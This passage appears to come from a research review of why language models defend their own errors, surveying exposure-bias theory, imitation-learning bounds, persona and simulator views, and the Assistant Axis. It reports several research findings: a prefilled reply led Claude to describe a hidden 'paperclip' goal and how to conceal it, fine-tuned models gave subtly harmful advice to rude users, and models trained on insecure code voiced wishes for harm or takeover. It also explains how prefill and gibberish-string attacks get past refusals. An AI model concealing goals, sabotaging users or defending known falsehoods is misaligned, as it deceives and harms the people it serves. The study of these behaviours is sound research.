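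The assumption that errors are independent also matters less than it seems. If e is the error rate when all the text so far is correct, the formula holds whatever happens after the first mistake, because the answer has already failed. If e is the average error rate over all tokens, including those after a mistake, and one mistake makes others more likely, the formula underestimates the chance of an error-free answer. Errors then cluster in fewer answers, so more answers have none.

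*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula in which each earlier failure adds to the risk of error at the current step, in proportion to a coefficient c. If every step has the same risk q after correct text, the risk at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the risk at step 50 is 11%, compared with a constant 1% when c is zero. By step 96 the formula gives more than 100%, so it can only describe the early steps. The paper offers it as an intuition and does not estimate c from data.

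Arbuzov and colleagues mainly attack the assumption that every token is equally risky. They cite a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. They call these key tokens and replace LeCun's formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non, the error rate of the others, approaches zero as context builds up. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens with a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere. If 90 tokens are key, the answer is entirely right 40% of the time. If only 20 are, the figure is 82%.

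If key tokens made up a fixed share of the text, the decay would still be exponential, only slower. Arbuzov and colleagues get their gentler curves by assuming that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They also report that taking a majority vote over many sampled solutions raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because voting would also help under LeCun's assumptions, where wrong solutions would scatter over many answers while right ones agreed.

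Their objection about repair is stronger. They note that models routinely revise earlier statements partway through an answer, and a revised mistake need not spoil the result. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) allows for minor errors differently, by accepting any output whose distance from a reference stays within a set tolerance. For code, the distance could be the number of failed tests, so a clumsy variable name would not increase it.

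Arbuzov and colleagues expect a wrong key token, unlike a minor slip, to move the model into another region of its internal space, so that the later text fits the wrong choice. This is a fair description of snowballing, but they attribute it to how networks arrange meanings internally, not to the difference between training and use.

### Why log loss can prevent the growth

Teacher forcing scores one token at a time, but the total score depends on the probability of the whole document. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the sum of the log losses is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the document. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, use this fact to ask whether teacher forcing should be called biased. They point out that minimising the log loss is the same as minimising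 the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between human documents and the model's distribution over documents. The model samples from its own distribution when it writes.

A network that reached the minimum loss would therefore write every document as often as people do. Its text would be statistically identical to its training text, so the mismatch that causes exposure bias would not exist.

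Real networks learn from limited data and stop short of the minimum. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out how much this costs. They assume that the true distribution is one of those the network could represent. In the form that applies to text, their result is

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

D is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of model-written and human-written documents, which is zero when the two are identical. |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses from, n is the number of training documents, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If each whole document gets a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the human average.

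Document length does not appear in the bound. Suppose log(|Π|/δ) is 100 and the model is trained on a million documents. Then D² is at most 0.0002 and D at most 0.014, so the model loses no more than 1.4 points out of 100, whether each document has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. More documents would lower this limit further.

Earlier analyses found that error grows with sequence length because they bounded the average error per step and then multiplied by the length, in case each error ruined everything after it. Foster and colleagues avoid the multiplication by analysing the probability of the whole sequence. They also prove that, without further assumptions, a learner that can consult the expert in situations the learner itself reaches cannot do better in the worst case than behaviour cloning with log loss.

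The result requires the network to use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. Otherwise, the number of candidate models grows with length. It also requires the total score to stay within a fixed range. If the score can increase by a point with each token, and the expert's choices vary as human writers' do, the number of training documents needed can still grow with the square of the length.

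Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training programs to imitate experts at controlling a simulated walking robot and playing the Atari game BeamRider, in runs of varying length. After scores were adjusted for length, the programs did no worse on longer runs, and in BeamRider they did slightly better. In simplified experiments with transformers that generate text, performance also depended little on length, though the result was less clear.

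The bound also barely constrains what a model does after a rare mistake. With D² at 0.0002, at most one document in 5,000 can be of a kind that no human would write, but the bound doesn't limit what the model does in that document. A model can therefore meet this guarantee about average quality and still behave very badly after its first false factorisation.

### When the network cannot represent the truth

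No network can represent the distribution of all human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens in this case, which statisticians call misspecification. They constructed problems in which some available model has a squared distance of at most ε² from the truth, while the model that log loss selects has a squared distance of order ε²H, where H is the length. (This ε measures whole documents, unlike the error rate per step above.)

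If ε² is 0.0001, the best available model loses at most one point out of 100. Ignoring constant factors, next-token prediction could choose a model with a squared distance of 0.1 for documents of 1,000 tokens, which would allow a loss of about 32 points. At 10,000 tokens, the bound no longer limits the loss. More training data does not help, because the training objective favors a model that scores better token by token over the best available one.

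Changing the loss does not remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token multiplies the best possible squared distance by a factor of at least order H. This includes the objectives in online imitation learning, where the learner trains in situations that it reached itself. Plain log loss can do far worse, for example when a model gives almost no probability to something people do write, but they describe a modified version that comes close to a factor of order H.

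A method that compares whole sequences could in principle avoid the growth in error entirely, but it is too slow to use. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, for a simplified class of models, no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the growth unless a standard assumption in cryptography is false.

These worst-case results show that errors grow with length on some problems, but they don't establish whether English text is one of them. Snowballing does, however, seem to begin with misspecification. A person may spend ten minutes checking before writing "9677 is prime". If a network must answer after one pass, and one pass can't test whether large numbers are prime, no setting of its parameters matches that person. The theory of Foster and colleagues then no longer applies, and that of Rohatgi and colleagues allows errors to grow.

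### Measuring the effect in text

Arora and colleagues turned the imitation-learning bounds into a measurement. At each step they compare the model's probabilities, p, with those of an oracle, o, that stands in for human writers. The error at that step is the average of log(o/p) over the tokens that the oracle might write next. Let ε be the average error on the oracle's text, and R the total error over l steps when the model continues its own text. Their two measures are

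AccErr = R / ε

%ExAccErr = 100 × (R − lε) / (lε)

If errors do not build up, the total error R over l steps equals lε, where ε is the error per step, and the excess is zero. If ε is 0.1 and R is 14 over 100 steps, the total without buildup would be 10, so the excess is 40%.

The model was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the oracle was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text. The model continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each to a length of up to 512 tokens. Arora and colleagues report that AccErr grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. The excess was 61% with greedy decoding, 39% with ordinary sampling, and 25% at a temperature of 1.2. Greedy decoding produced loops, such as a repeated sentence about a broken blockade.

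The usual measure of language models, average log loss on human text, barely reflects this problem. It correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on human text (0.9997) but only weakly with the error per step on the model's own text (0.40).

GPT-2's errors built up, but the excesses stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the εT² upper bound, which would allow an excess of 49,900% at 500 tokens. The oracle is also a weak measure of errors in strange text, because it too was trained by teacher forcing and may be no better than GPT-2 at continuing a passage that has gone wrong.

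Tianxing He and colleagues tested whether a model writes better when it continues human text than when it continues its own, as it should if its own text is a bad starting point. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue passages of 20 to 60 tokens that came either from real articles or from the model itself. By automatic measures of quality and variety, human openings improved the output by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow with the length of the opening. People who rated the continuations from 0 to 5 also gave similar scores to both kinds. After openings of 60 tokens, they rated quality at 3.61 for human openings and 3.59 for the model's own, and fit with the context at 3.93 and 3.80.

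For a more exact test, He and colleagues used a large model in place of human writers and trained a smaller one on its output, so that the true probabilities were known. The small model's next-word predictions were 1% to 3% further from the truth after its own text than after the large model's text, and this gap did not widen with length either. When the researchers shuffled the words of the opening, the predictions were 88% further off. So a badly damaged context does make predictions worse, but the model's own text does so far less.

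The model also recovered from a shuffled opening. Its writing improved as it went on, until little of the damage was left. Tianxing He and colleagues suggest that this recovery keeps errors from building up. They add that log loss makes a severe mismatch unlikely. If a network predicts badly after a certain word, that word was probably rare in its training text, so the network will seldom write it.

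The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling and short passages, and in Arora's results, sampling also produced a smaller excess than greedy decoding. Neither study covers what happens after a false claim. A model can recover from shuffled words by returning to grammatical English. A false sentence about a prime number is already grammatical, so this kind of recovery would not correct it, and the sentences that build on it would score well for fluency.

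### Audio and small models

Exposure bias is stronger in audio. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to clean noisy recordings by predicting tokens that stand for short slices of sound. They ran speech recognition on the cleaned recordings and counted how many words differed from the clean originals. With one type of token, the word error rate was 18.29% when the model was given the correct earlier tokens and 37.50% when it used its own predictions. With another type, the rate rose from 27.32% to 55.96%.

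Della Libera and colleagues point out that these models predict several tokens for each moment of sound, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. They also trained on no more than a hundred hours of speech. Part of the gap may also come from the correct earlier tokens themselves, which are part of the answer and give the model information about the clean recording that it would otherwise have to guess. The comparison therefore probably overstates the harm from unfamiliar input. The third type of token in the study, which records mainly linguistic content, had a smaller gap (20.81% against 27.73%), closer to the mild effect in text.

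Small models that learn to copy large ones show the problem too. In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with one to two billion parameters to imitate models with seven to eight billion that answer questions about images. When the small models continued their own answers, their accumulated error rose further and further above their error on training text. Rohatgi and colleagues give a weaker model copying a stronger one as an example of misspecification, so their theory suggests that the error should grow in this case.

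### Does one false claim lead to another?

Of these studies, Chakrabarti's from July 2026 comes closest to measuring snowballing, because it tracks whether claims are true. Open models of various sizes wrote long factual answers, and Chakrabarti checked whether each claim was supported. An unsupported claim made the next one more likely to be unsupported, and the increase was larger in a model with 8 billion parameters than in the smallest model.

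| Chance that the next claim is unsupported | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After a supported claim | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| After an unsupported claim | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

(The middle row follows from the other two.)

Part of the rise in the ratio is arithmetic. When 74% of claims are unsupported anyway, the ratio cannot exceed 1.35, because no probability exceeds 1. But the difference between the first two rows also grows, from 6 percentage points to 21, so an error seems to matter more in the larger model.

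Larger models are still more accurate throughout their answers. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims in answers from the model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 63% at the start to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the share rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The claim in the paper's title that bigger models snowball faster refers to the relative increase.

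Errors could also cluster because a topic is hard, or because biographies often start with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones. Chakrabarti controlled for the topic by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the ratio stayed above 1. This is a demanding check, because dropping answers that were entirely supported or entirely unsupported tends to make errors look less clustered. But it doesn't rule out clustering that occurs because one part of an answer is harder than another.

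Chakrabarti compared each model's probabilities with those of a larger model reading the same text. At the first unsupported claim, the smaller model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the larger model both jumped. The uncertainty halved within a single token, but the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve, so the smaller model regained confidence while its predictions still differed from the larger model's.

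Chakrabarti then altered the smaller model's probabilities after an error, so that its disagreement with the larger model varied less from token to token but stayed the same on average. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. The method uses the larger model at many steps, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge and not from breaking a chain of errors. The larger model also learnt from human documents, so the measure misses false claims that both models would support. The study has only one author, and other groups should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures.

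Exposure bias fits the finding that errors follow errors, but it fits the trend with model size less well. A larger model predicts human text better, so its own writing should be closer to its training text and lead to fewer further errors. The author mixture described in the previous section explains the trend more easily, since a single false claim should shift a better predictor's estimate of the author more.

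### Worse text, or text that agrees with the error?

Exposure bias predicts that a model's text will get worse after a mistake, but not how. In an unfamiliar situation, a model might repeat itself, change the subject, write nonsense or even return to the truth. GPT-4 did something much more specific when it wrote that 9677 equals 13 × 745. The sentence is grammatical and relevant, and the false factorization supports GPT-4's earlier claim that 9677 is not prime.

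The explanation needs a further assumption to predict that a model will agree with its own errors. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) supply one in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. They argue that fine-tuning on expert examples teaches a model that all the preceding steps are correct, so a model that drifts off course fails to notice and keeps reasoning from the flawed text because it "never learns to recover from failure".

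But this assumption is about what the documents contain, so it is a version of the coherent-document explanation. It would apply equally to a model trained on its own writing, unless someone had corrected the mistakes in that writing. The assumption is also too strong for pretraining, where many documents contain errors.

A model with no exposure bias can have strong consistency pressure or none. In the previous section's example of careful and careless authors, the best predictor of their documents matches the true probabilities everywhere, so the text it generates has the same distribution as theirs and its exposure bias is zero. Yet it almost never takes back a false "not prime". He and colleagues mention a model that chooses each word without regard to the words before it. That model has no exposure bias either, but it also has no consistency pressure, because its earlier claims don't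 affect what it writes next.

Arora's metric compares the model with an oracle that continues the same text the way a human author would, so it detects only behaviour that differs from the oracle's. If the oracle would also defend a false claim in that text, the model's defence of it adds nothing to the measured error.

False statements in PHRBench's prompts also lowered accuracy. Such statements can be ordinary human prose, so a lack of training on machine-written text is a poor explanation for the drop.

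Exposure bias explains more where human text offers little guidance, such as after a made-up factorisation, when the network has to extrapolate. It explains why the result may be unreliable, while the result's tendency to support the mistake comes from the habits of human authors.

Exposure bias could also make a model less likely to retract a false statement than the people whose writing it imitates. To test this, researchers could give people and models the same false statements in the middle of a text and compare how often each goes on to retract them. If models retracted less often, exposure bias might explain the difference, but so might the copying shortcuts that Xu and colleagues found. Yang and Jia measured how often models retract. The rate for people, on which the coherent-document explanation also depends, has not been measured.

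## What changes if the model is thought of as playing a character?

In the simulator view, a chat reply is the next line of a character the model is playing. Whether the model stands by a false claim then depends on which character seems to have made it and what that character would do next.

### From simulators to the Assistant

The idea spread through *Simulators*, an essay posted in September 2022 by a writer using the name janus. *Simulators* argues that GPT-3, a base model, is neither an agent with goals nor an oracle that tries to give true answers. The network is more like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like the people and objects those laws govern. The essay calls the network the simulator and the characters simulacra. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 belongs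 to the character that the prompt produced, and another prompt may produce a character who answers correctly.

The essay also warns that if a prompt draws out an answer too early, everything after the answer can become a rationalization of it. Zhang and colleagues measured much the same effect the following year.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots, partly to discourage people from treating them as human. The chatbot it describes is a base model with a short script in front of the conversation, which introduces a helpful AI and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is whatever someone who fits that introduction would say. As the conversation grows, it adds to the introduction or overrides it, so the character can change. The paper compares the model to an improviser. The model keeps a range of possible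 characters open, each with its own probability, and narrows the range as it goes, rather than studying one part in advance.

Their paper is about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended the account to the assistants that people use, and made two main claims. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. (A persona, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it, is the set of traits, values and style that persists across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona if the values stay the same.)

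Marks and colleagues treat each post-training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. They ask what sort of character would give this reply to this message, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. The reasoning resembles the author-mixture formula, except that the evidence changes the network's parameters as well as its context. They think the claim that post-training only reweights existing characters is too strong. For example, no speaker in the pretraining text knew the syntax Claude uses to call software tools, so Claude had to learn it later. On their account, Claude learnt that the Assistant knows the syntax.

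### Twenty questions and a secret goal

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain how a character takes shape. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. A person keeps the same object in mind throughout the game. A model told to think of an object instead generates answers that agree with its earlier ones, without picking an object. Each answer rules out some objects, and if the player gives up, the model names one that still fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

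Suppose 1,024 objects are possible and each answer rules out half of them. Sixteen remain after six answers, and one after ten. The ten answers together determine the object, even if the model sampled some of them almost at random. In this account, characters work the same way. Each line rules out, or makes less likely, the characters who were unlikely to have written it, and the next line comes from those that remain.

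Consistency does no harm in the game, because the earlier answers are the only facts about the object. Whether 9677 is prime does not depend on the conversation, so a reply can fit every earlier line and still be false. (Shanahan and colleagues note an easy repair for the game, which is to have the model write its object down in a hidden note first.)

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what makes it different from other AI assistants, and prefilled its private reasoning with a sentence that broke off after "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to avoid revealing this, and then wrote an ordinary, friendly answer. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded such a goal. They think the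 model drew on familiar stories to find a plausible secret for an AI character.

The unfinished sentence made a character without a secret goal very unlikely. The AI from the stories was an obvious choice among the remaining characters, and the model went on to behave as such an AI would. But this is a single completion, and a model that just finished the sentence with the most common phrase would also write "making paperclips". The wish to hide the goal was already in the prefill.

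Prefills that get round a model's refusals work in a similar way. If someone starts the reply to a harmful request with a cheerful offer to help, the only consistent continuation is to help. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for some attacks that use apparent gibberish. The attacker searches for a string that makes the reply open with agreement, and the model then infers that the Assistant is complying.

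### An author can know that a character is wrong

So far, this is the same idea as the author mixture, with characters in place of authors. The simulator view adds that a story has an author as well as a character, and the author may know better. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake, may share the character's belief, or may be using the digits for something else, such as a coded message to readers. Only the coded message would count against their model, because only then has the author stopped trying to write the character as well as possible.

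In snowballing, an intended mistake would mean that the network represents "9677 = 13 × 745" as false but writes it anyway, because a character who has just called 9677 composite would offer factors. A shared mistake would mean that the network does not have a better answer. GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims in new sessions, which favors the first reading, though checking a factor is easier than finding one. The author-mixture formula can also describe novelists who write mistaken characters, so the mathematics does not separate the two views. The difference is that, if the model is playing a character, researchers should find both a record of the truth and a record of what the character would claim inside the network. Joshi and colleagues found both in their small transformers trained on arithmetic.

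In full-sized models the evidence is less clear. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) identifies directions in the internal state of Gemma, Google's open model, that separate true answers from false ones. The researchers replayed conversations that involved role-play, including a published one about whether a model is conscious. Gemma's representations of generic facts stayed roughly the same, but those of questions related to the conversation could change dramatically. The change appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the researchers could reliably read off factuality, and persisted in the later layers. On the subject of the role-play, this measure seems to follow the character more than the author behind it, though the network might still represent the author's judgment elsewhere. It is also unclear how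 much a conversation about consciousness reveals about arithmetic, where the right answer is not in dispute.

Another possibility is that the character doesn't know the claim is false. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, whose denial is honest, whenever the Olympics come up. Similarly, a model that has written a false claim might shift towards a character who knows less and would defend the claim in good faith.

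In this view, the strength of the pull toward consistency also depends on the character. In an invented example, 95% of the weight is on a candid assistant, who makes a certain kind of mistake 5% of the time and then admits it 80% of the time. The other 5% is on a bluffer, who makes the mistake half the time and admits it 1% of the time. After one mistake, the bluffer's share rises from 5% to 34%, and the chance of an admission is 53%. If the model defends the mistake instead, the bluffer's share rises to 72%, and the chance of an admission at the next opportunity falls to 23%. A candid character therefore retracts far more often than the authors in the earlier example, who retracted 2.9% of the time, but each defence makes a later retraction less likely.

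Developers intend the Assistant to be honest, yet Yang and Jia found that three small models retracted at most about a quarter of the wrong answers that they would contradict elsewhere. The Assistant in those models may not be very candid about its own errors, the wrong answer may have made some other character more likely, or the model may have failed to check the answer while writing. The retraction rates are consistent with all three explanations.

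### Narrow training that spreads

Some evidence for the persona selection model comes from cases where training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more broadly. After Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what kind of person would behave this way. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious, and a person who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

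If the model is playing a character, changing what a behaviour implies about that character should change how the model generalizes from it. In inoculation prompting, researchers train on the same insecure code but rewrite the user's message to ask for it, and the trained model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

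Studies of models' internal states support the same view. In a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity, whose strength controlled the bad behaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Other researchers found directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy". Training data, system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and examples in the context can all shift the model along these directions. This makes it more plausible that a line in a conversation can act on the character as a training example does, though it doesn't show how strongly a single false sentence acts.

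*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports part of this account and challenges another part. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, in ordinary chats on other subjects, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the sabotage stories, the rate with rude users was below 1%. In further experiments, helpful characters responded to a trigger by talking about bees, and dismissive ones by talking about crows. The Assistant mostly learned to talk about bees. When a system prompt gave the model an unhelpful persona, it behaved more like the unhelpful characters.

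The researchers think their results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained only human characters. The school-play comparison also suggests that writing a villain on request should teach a model only to write villains. A defender of the persona selection model could answer that users in the training examples asked for a story and never mentioned sabotage, so the Assistant chose the plot, and that choice may be weak evidence about it. Either way, the Assistant seems to take on traits from characters who resemble it, which is hard to explain if it has no connection with the characters learnt in pretraining.

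### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant's place among other characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. In every role, each model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A separate model discarded the answers that did not express the role. The researchers averaged each model's internal state over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, then searched for the directions along which these vectors differ most.

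The main direction was almost the same in all three models, with pairwise correlations above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures lay towards one end, and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from the professional extreme. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average internal state of the default Assistant minus the average across the other roles.

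Pushing a model's internal state along the axis changed who it appeared to be. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. After a push away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also tested prompts that ask a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests alone. A push towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers.

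To see where the axis comes from, the researchers took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When the researchers pushed the base models towards the Assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the base models already had a direction for helpful professionals, and post-training seems to have built the Assistant around it.

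The Assistant also drifts. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The authors conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the Assistant. To hold a model in place they developed activation capping, which changes its internal state h at chosen layers:

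h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the minimum for that position. If v has length 1, τ is 10 and the position is 6, the formula adds 4v to bring the position up to 10. A position of 12 stays as it is. Capping cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of general ability.

The content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next reply along the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it predicted the change from the model's previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position. This fits poorly with the idea that a character's own lines keep it consistent, at least for this trait. However, the user's messages were themselves replies to what the model had written,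 so the experiment does not fully separate the two influences.

In a further test, the model received a role-play instruction and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the Assistant, the more often its second reply was harmful (r between 0.39 and 0.52). The character seems to persist from one reply to the next, but the role-play instruction alone could have influenced both. The researchers did not test whether a model further from the Assistant is less willing to take back a false claim. It might be more willing, since a ghost may care less about sounding sure than a consultant, a character closer to the Assistant.

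### Is there anything besides the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character's traits explain all of an AI assistant's behaviour. They describe several possible accounts of what else might shape it, and say they don't know which is right.

| Picture | What exists besides the Assistant | Would knowing the Assistant be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral engine that runs the simulation | Yes, apart from faults in the engine |
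| Router | A simple mechanism that picks which character to play | Not always |
| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant and may distort the part | No |
| Narrative | A story about the Assistant, which may turn dark | No |
| Shoggoth | A model with its own, possibly alien, goals, which wears the Assistant as a mask | No |

The shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction that critics of AI use as a symbol for the model behind the friendly manner. These views of the model differ on when the Assistant would retract an error. If a neutral engine runs an honest Assistant, the Assistant should admit any error that the engine lets it notice. If the model is instead writing a story, even an honest Assistant might persist in an error because the plot requires it.

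One of their experiments is evidence against the purest form of the operating-system picture. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message from a user who promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will ask a probability question about dice, and if it lands tails, the user will ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model typically gave the two about equal probability across 50 versions of the test. A pure predictor of what users write should not favour the result that suits the Assistant. The operating-system picture could still be right if the Assistant's traits leak into other characters, and the shoggoth and narrative pictures can also explain this finding.

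Another observation counts against the strong shoggoth view, in which the model has its own goals behind the character it plays. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a base model would. A model with its own goals would presumably show some sign of them without that formatting, but Marks and colleagues see such signs only in rare cases.

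### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the view can fit almost any outcome. If training on insecure code had left models well behaved, for example, a supporter could have said that the Assistant had become a careless programmer, since most insecure code comes from careless people who mean no harm. Supporters reply that the training examples do not look careless, because every time the model fills in a few lines of code, it adds a vulnerability. They add that the view only requires malicious behaviour to become more common than before training, which it did. The bird names are also hard to explain away, since few modern writers use them.

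The objection has more force for consistency pressure, because defending a false claim fits a proud character and retracting it fits a candid one. Marks and colleagues even explain a character who does both. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that it is, replied that it is not, and then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model represents the Assistant both as someone who answers "No" to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic and as someone knowledgeable, and fails to combine the two. GPT-4 also opened with "No" when asked whether numbers such as 9677 were prime, but it then made up factors. A simpler explanation of the difference is that the answer to 3 + 5 is obvious and whether 9677 is prime is not. This agrees with the even-number test by Kumaran and colleagues, in which the model usually abandoned a planted answer that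 was plainly wrong.

Researchers can test this view by measuring the character first and the behaviour afterwards. The experiments with bees and crows come close, because the researchers varied which characters resembled the Assistant and then counted whose habits it adopted. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for retractions, for example by rating how candid several personas are and then giving each the same false statement to continue.

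A deeper objection is that post-training may produce something other than a simulated character. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might break down after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. Post-trained models also have some features that their base models lack, and they can recognise text they are generating, which *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) treats as a sign of something like a self-model.

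Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Features found in a base model mostly carry over to its post-trained version, and in one comparison fewer than 1% were new. They concede that this argument may weaken as developers do more post-training, but their impression is that the persona selection model predicted assistants' behaviour no worse in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an intermediate position, in which the Assistant is still one of the model's characters but a privileged one, more stable than the fleeting roles of the original simulator view. If so, the Assistant would keep its commitments across conversations as well as within them, and a model that defends a claim in one conversation and rejects it in the next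 would not be showing the Assistant's settled opinion.

Even if the Assistant is a character, developers may have described it too thinly. A comment on *the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argues that developers should not make an assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor, because that description is self-referential, so it leaves the character under-determined, and because it encourages a negative self-image. If the comment is right, the model's own earlier text would have more influence on which character it plays, and a single false claim could more easily lead it to play one who defends errors.

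## Does the pull change when the same text is labelled as the user's?

Role labels separate the user's words from the assistant's in a chat transcript, so a researcher can put the same false statement, word for word, in either turn. Explanations of the pull toward consistency differ on how changing the turn should affect it.

### What each explanation predicts

Under the coherent-document explanation, each speaker's text should be consistent with itself, but a new speaker may contradict the previous one. Role labels mark who is speaking, so the pull toward consistency with an error should be strong when the error is labelled as the assistant's and much weaker when it is labelled as the user's.

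The example about 9677 shows how large the gap could be. An author who had written "not prime" took it back 2.9% of the time. Suppose a second person now replies, drawn from the same mix of nine careful people to one careless one, and that careful people correct someone else's error 60% of the time and careless people 10% (these rates are invented too). The reply contains a correction with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. A perfect predictor of such conversations would therefore correct the error 19 times as often when it is labelled as someone else's as when it is labelled as the writer's own, even though the predictor knows the same things in both cases.

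Exposure bias, in its plain form, depends on where the tokens came from. Labelling a sentence as the user's doesn't change whether the model generated it or a researcher planted it, so the label should make hardly any difference.

On the persona view, only text with the assistant's label is evidence about the Assistant. A user's belief that 1 + 1 = 3 is no evidence about whether the Assistant can add. Both this view and the coherent-document explanation therefore predict a weaker pull when the text is labelled as the user's. On the coherent-document explanation, the same effect should appear between any two speakers, even in a base model, whereas the persona view attributes it to a special status that the assistant's label acquired in post-training.

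The label doesn't affect copying, because an induction head works the same way whoever's turn the earlier text was in. Deference to the user, the rival cause from the 2023 snowballing debate, should make a model accept an error more readily when the user makes it.

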